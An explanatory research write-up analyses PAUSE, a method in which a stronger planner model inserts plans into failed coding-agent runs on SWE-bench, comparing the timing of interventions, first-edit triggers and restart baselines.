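A weak or mistaken plan can also make results worse. When Qwen3-30B-Thinking wrote PAUSE's plans for recorded runs, overall success fell from 45.6% to 43.4%. Of 178 tasks that the agent had originally solved, 26 failed with these plans, compared with 10 when it resumed without a plan and 10 with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. Strong planners also make mistakes. In a test of SAGE, a method that writes a new plan after a complete run, GPT-5.2-Codex directed the agent to a file that didn't exist. The agent searched for it for ten steps and stopped without producing a patch, although it had solved the same issue without the plan.

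GPT-5.6 Sol may also have memorized some of the fixes, as GPT-5.2 had in OpenAI's audit, and as the planner it could have passed them to the executor. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A run in which the planner saw only the issue, without the agent's transcript, would show how much it contributes before seeing any evidence. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol as the coding agent would show how many of the issues it can solve by itself. The published results include neither run.

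In the live OpenHands experiment, the unmodified agent solved 20.6% of the same 223 tasks by starting again, while only 4.0% of the failed runs succeeded when they resumed without a plan. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but starting over looks more useful than having the agent write its own plan halfway through a failed run. With PAUSE, the live agent solved 40.4%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's help added about 20 percentage points over a fresh attempt.

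### Whether the plan has to come before the edit

Patel and colleagues tested the effect of a plan's timing by making four versions of failed Qwen3-coder runs, each with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol inserted at a different point. GPT-5.6 Sol based each plan on the transcript up to that point, and the agent had the same number of further steps in every version. The researchers could restore and grade all four versions for 161 tasks.

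| Point at which the agent received the plan | Failures recovered (of 161) |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 43 (26.7%) |
| At the last reasoning step before the first source edit | 56 (34.8%) |
| Immediately before the first source edit | 50 (31.1%) |
| After 90% of the actions | 50 (31.1%) |

The researchers write that their experiments confirm the first edit as a balance between too little evidence and too much commitment. None of the differences from the second row was statistically significant, even in larger pairwise comparisons (*p* = 0.12 for the earliest point, 0.39 for the point immediately before the edit and 0.62 for the latest). In a smaller test with 29 tasks, intervening at the first source edit and waiting for a later one each recovered 15 failures.

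The live version of PAUSE also doesn't intervene at the point that gave the best result. It intervenes at the first edit, which corresponds most closely to the third row, where the result was the same as after 90% of the actions. By then the agent had usually changed the code. An early edit may therefore do little lasting harm if good advice follows, at least in a benchmark where the agent can undo its changes. The first edit is useful as a trigger mainly because a program can recognize it without knowing how long the run will be.

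The earliest plans recovered about three quarters as many failures as the plans in the second row. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently write many useful plans after seeing only a fifth of the agent's actions. The agent could investigate further after receiving the plan, so this result doesn't show that the rest of the investigation was unnecessary.

Keeping the earlier investigation also made little difference to the number of repairs, and its main benefit was saving computation. Fresh agents given the same plans, the original code and a full budget solved 81 of the 223 tasks, compared with 79 for the resumed runs.

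### What a first edit at 60% shows

Patel and colleagues chose their trigger after examining 500 recorded Qwen3-coder runs on SWE-bench Verified. The agent requested an edit to a source file in 476 of them. The median first request came 60% of the way through the agent's actions, and 80.5% came after the midpoint. Before that request, the agent spent much of the run running commands and reading files.

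This counts against the view that agents edit immediately, though that view may fit some older agents better. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-agent and OpenHands, when running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote tests only after writing a patch. Some models do move quickly from reading to patching, as the DeepSeek models did without a plan.

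The harness may partly explain the late first edit. The recorded runs that PAUSE restored came from OpenHands, whose standard instructions tell the agent to explore the code and reproduce the issue before editing. The same model might edit sooner if its prompt contained only the issue.

The method can also miss earlier edits, because it counts only requests to the file editor. In 13 of the recorded runs that solved their issue, the agent never made such a request for a source file. An empty patch can't pass the benchmark's tests, so the agent must have changed the code in another way, probably with shell commands. Agents in other runs may also have edited code with shell commands before their first counted edit.

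The percentage of a run completed by the first edit doesn't measure how much the agent investigated, because it also depends on how much the agent does afterwards. Suppose the shop's agent takes five actions to read `invoice.py` and reproduce the crash, edits line 88 with its sixth, and finishes after ten. Its first edit comes at 60%, although it has never opened `customers.py`. If it skips validation and submits after seven actions, the figure rises to 86% with no more investigation.

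Long investigations can nevertheless be necessary. In LivePlan's tests on SWE-bench Pro, the monitor flagged prolonged navigation in 48.7% of MiniMax-M2.5's runs, but skipped phases or premature patching in only 1.9%. In one run on Ansible, a tool for managing computers, LivePlan interrupted the agent at step 14, advised it to start editing and named all five parts of the correct repair. The agent made some of the changes, later reversed one and submitted an incomplete patch. In a run without the interruption, the same model kept reading until step 24 and then wrote a successful patch. A single pair of runs can't prove that the advice caused the failure, but being told what to change was evidently not enough for this agent to complete the repair.

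Investigating does not guarantee the right decision either. Action bias can appear after an agent has gathered enough evidence as well as before, as the ImpasseBench runs without a bug showed.

Patel and colleagues also gave failed runs the reasoning from a successful attempt at the same issue. In 64 of 97 pairs, the agent then solved the issue at least once in three tries. A repair was still possible after the failed investigation in those pairs, but the added reasoning may have supplied facts that the investigation had missed. Researchers could test this directly on recorded trajectories by comparing the code an agent read before its first edit with ContextBench's annotations.
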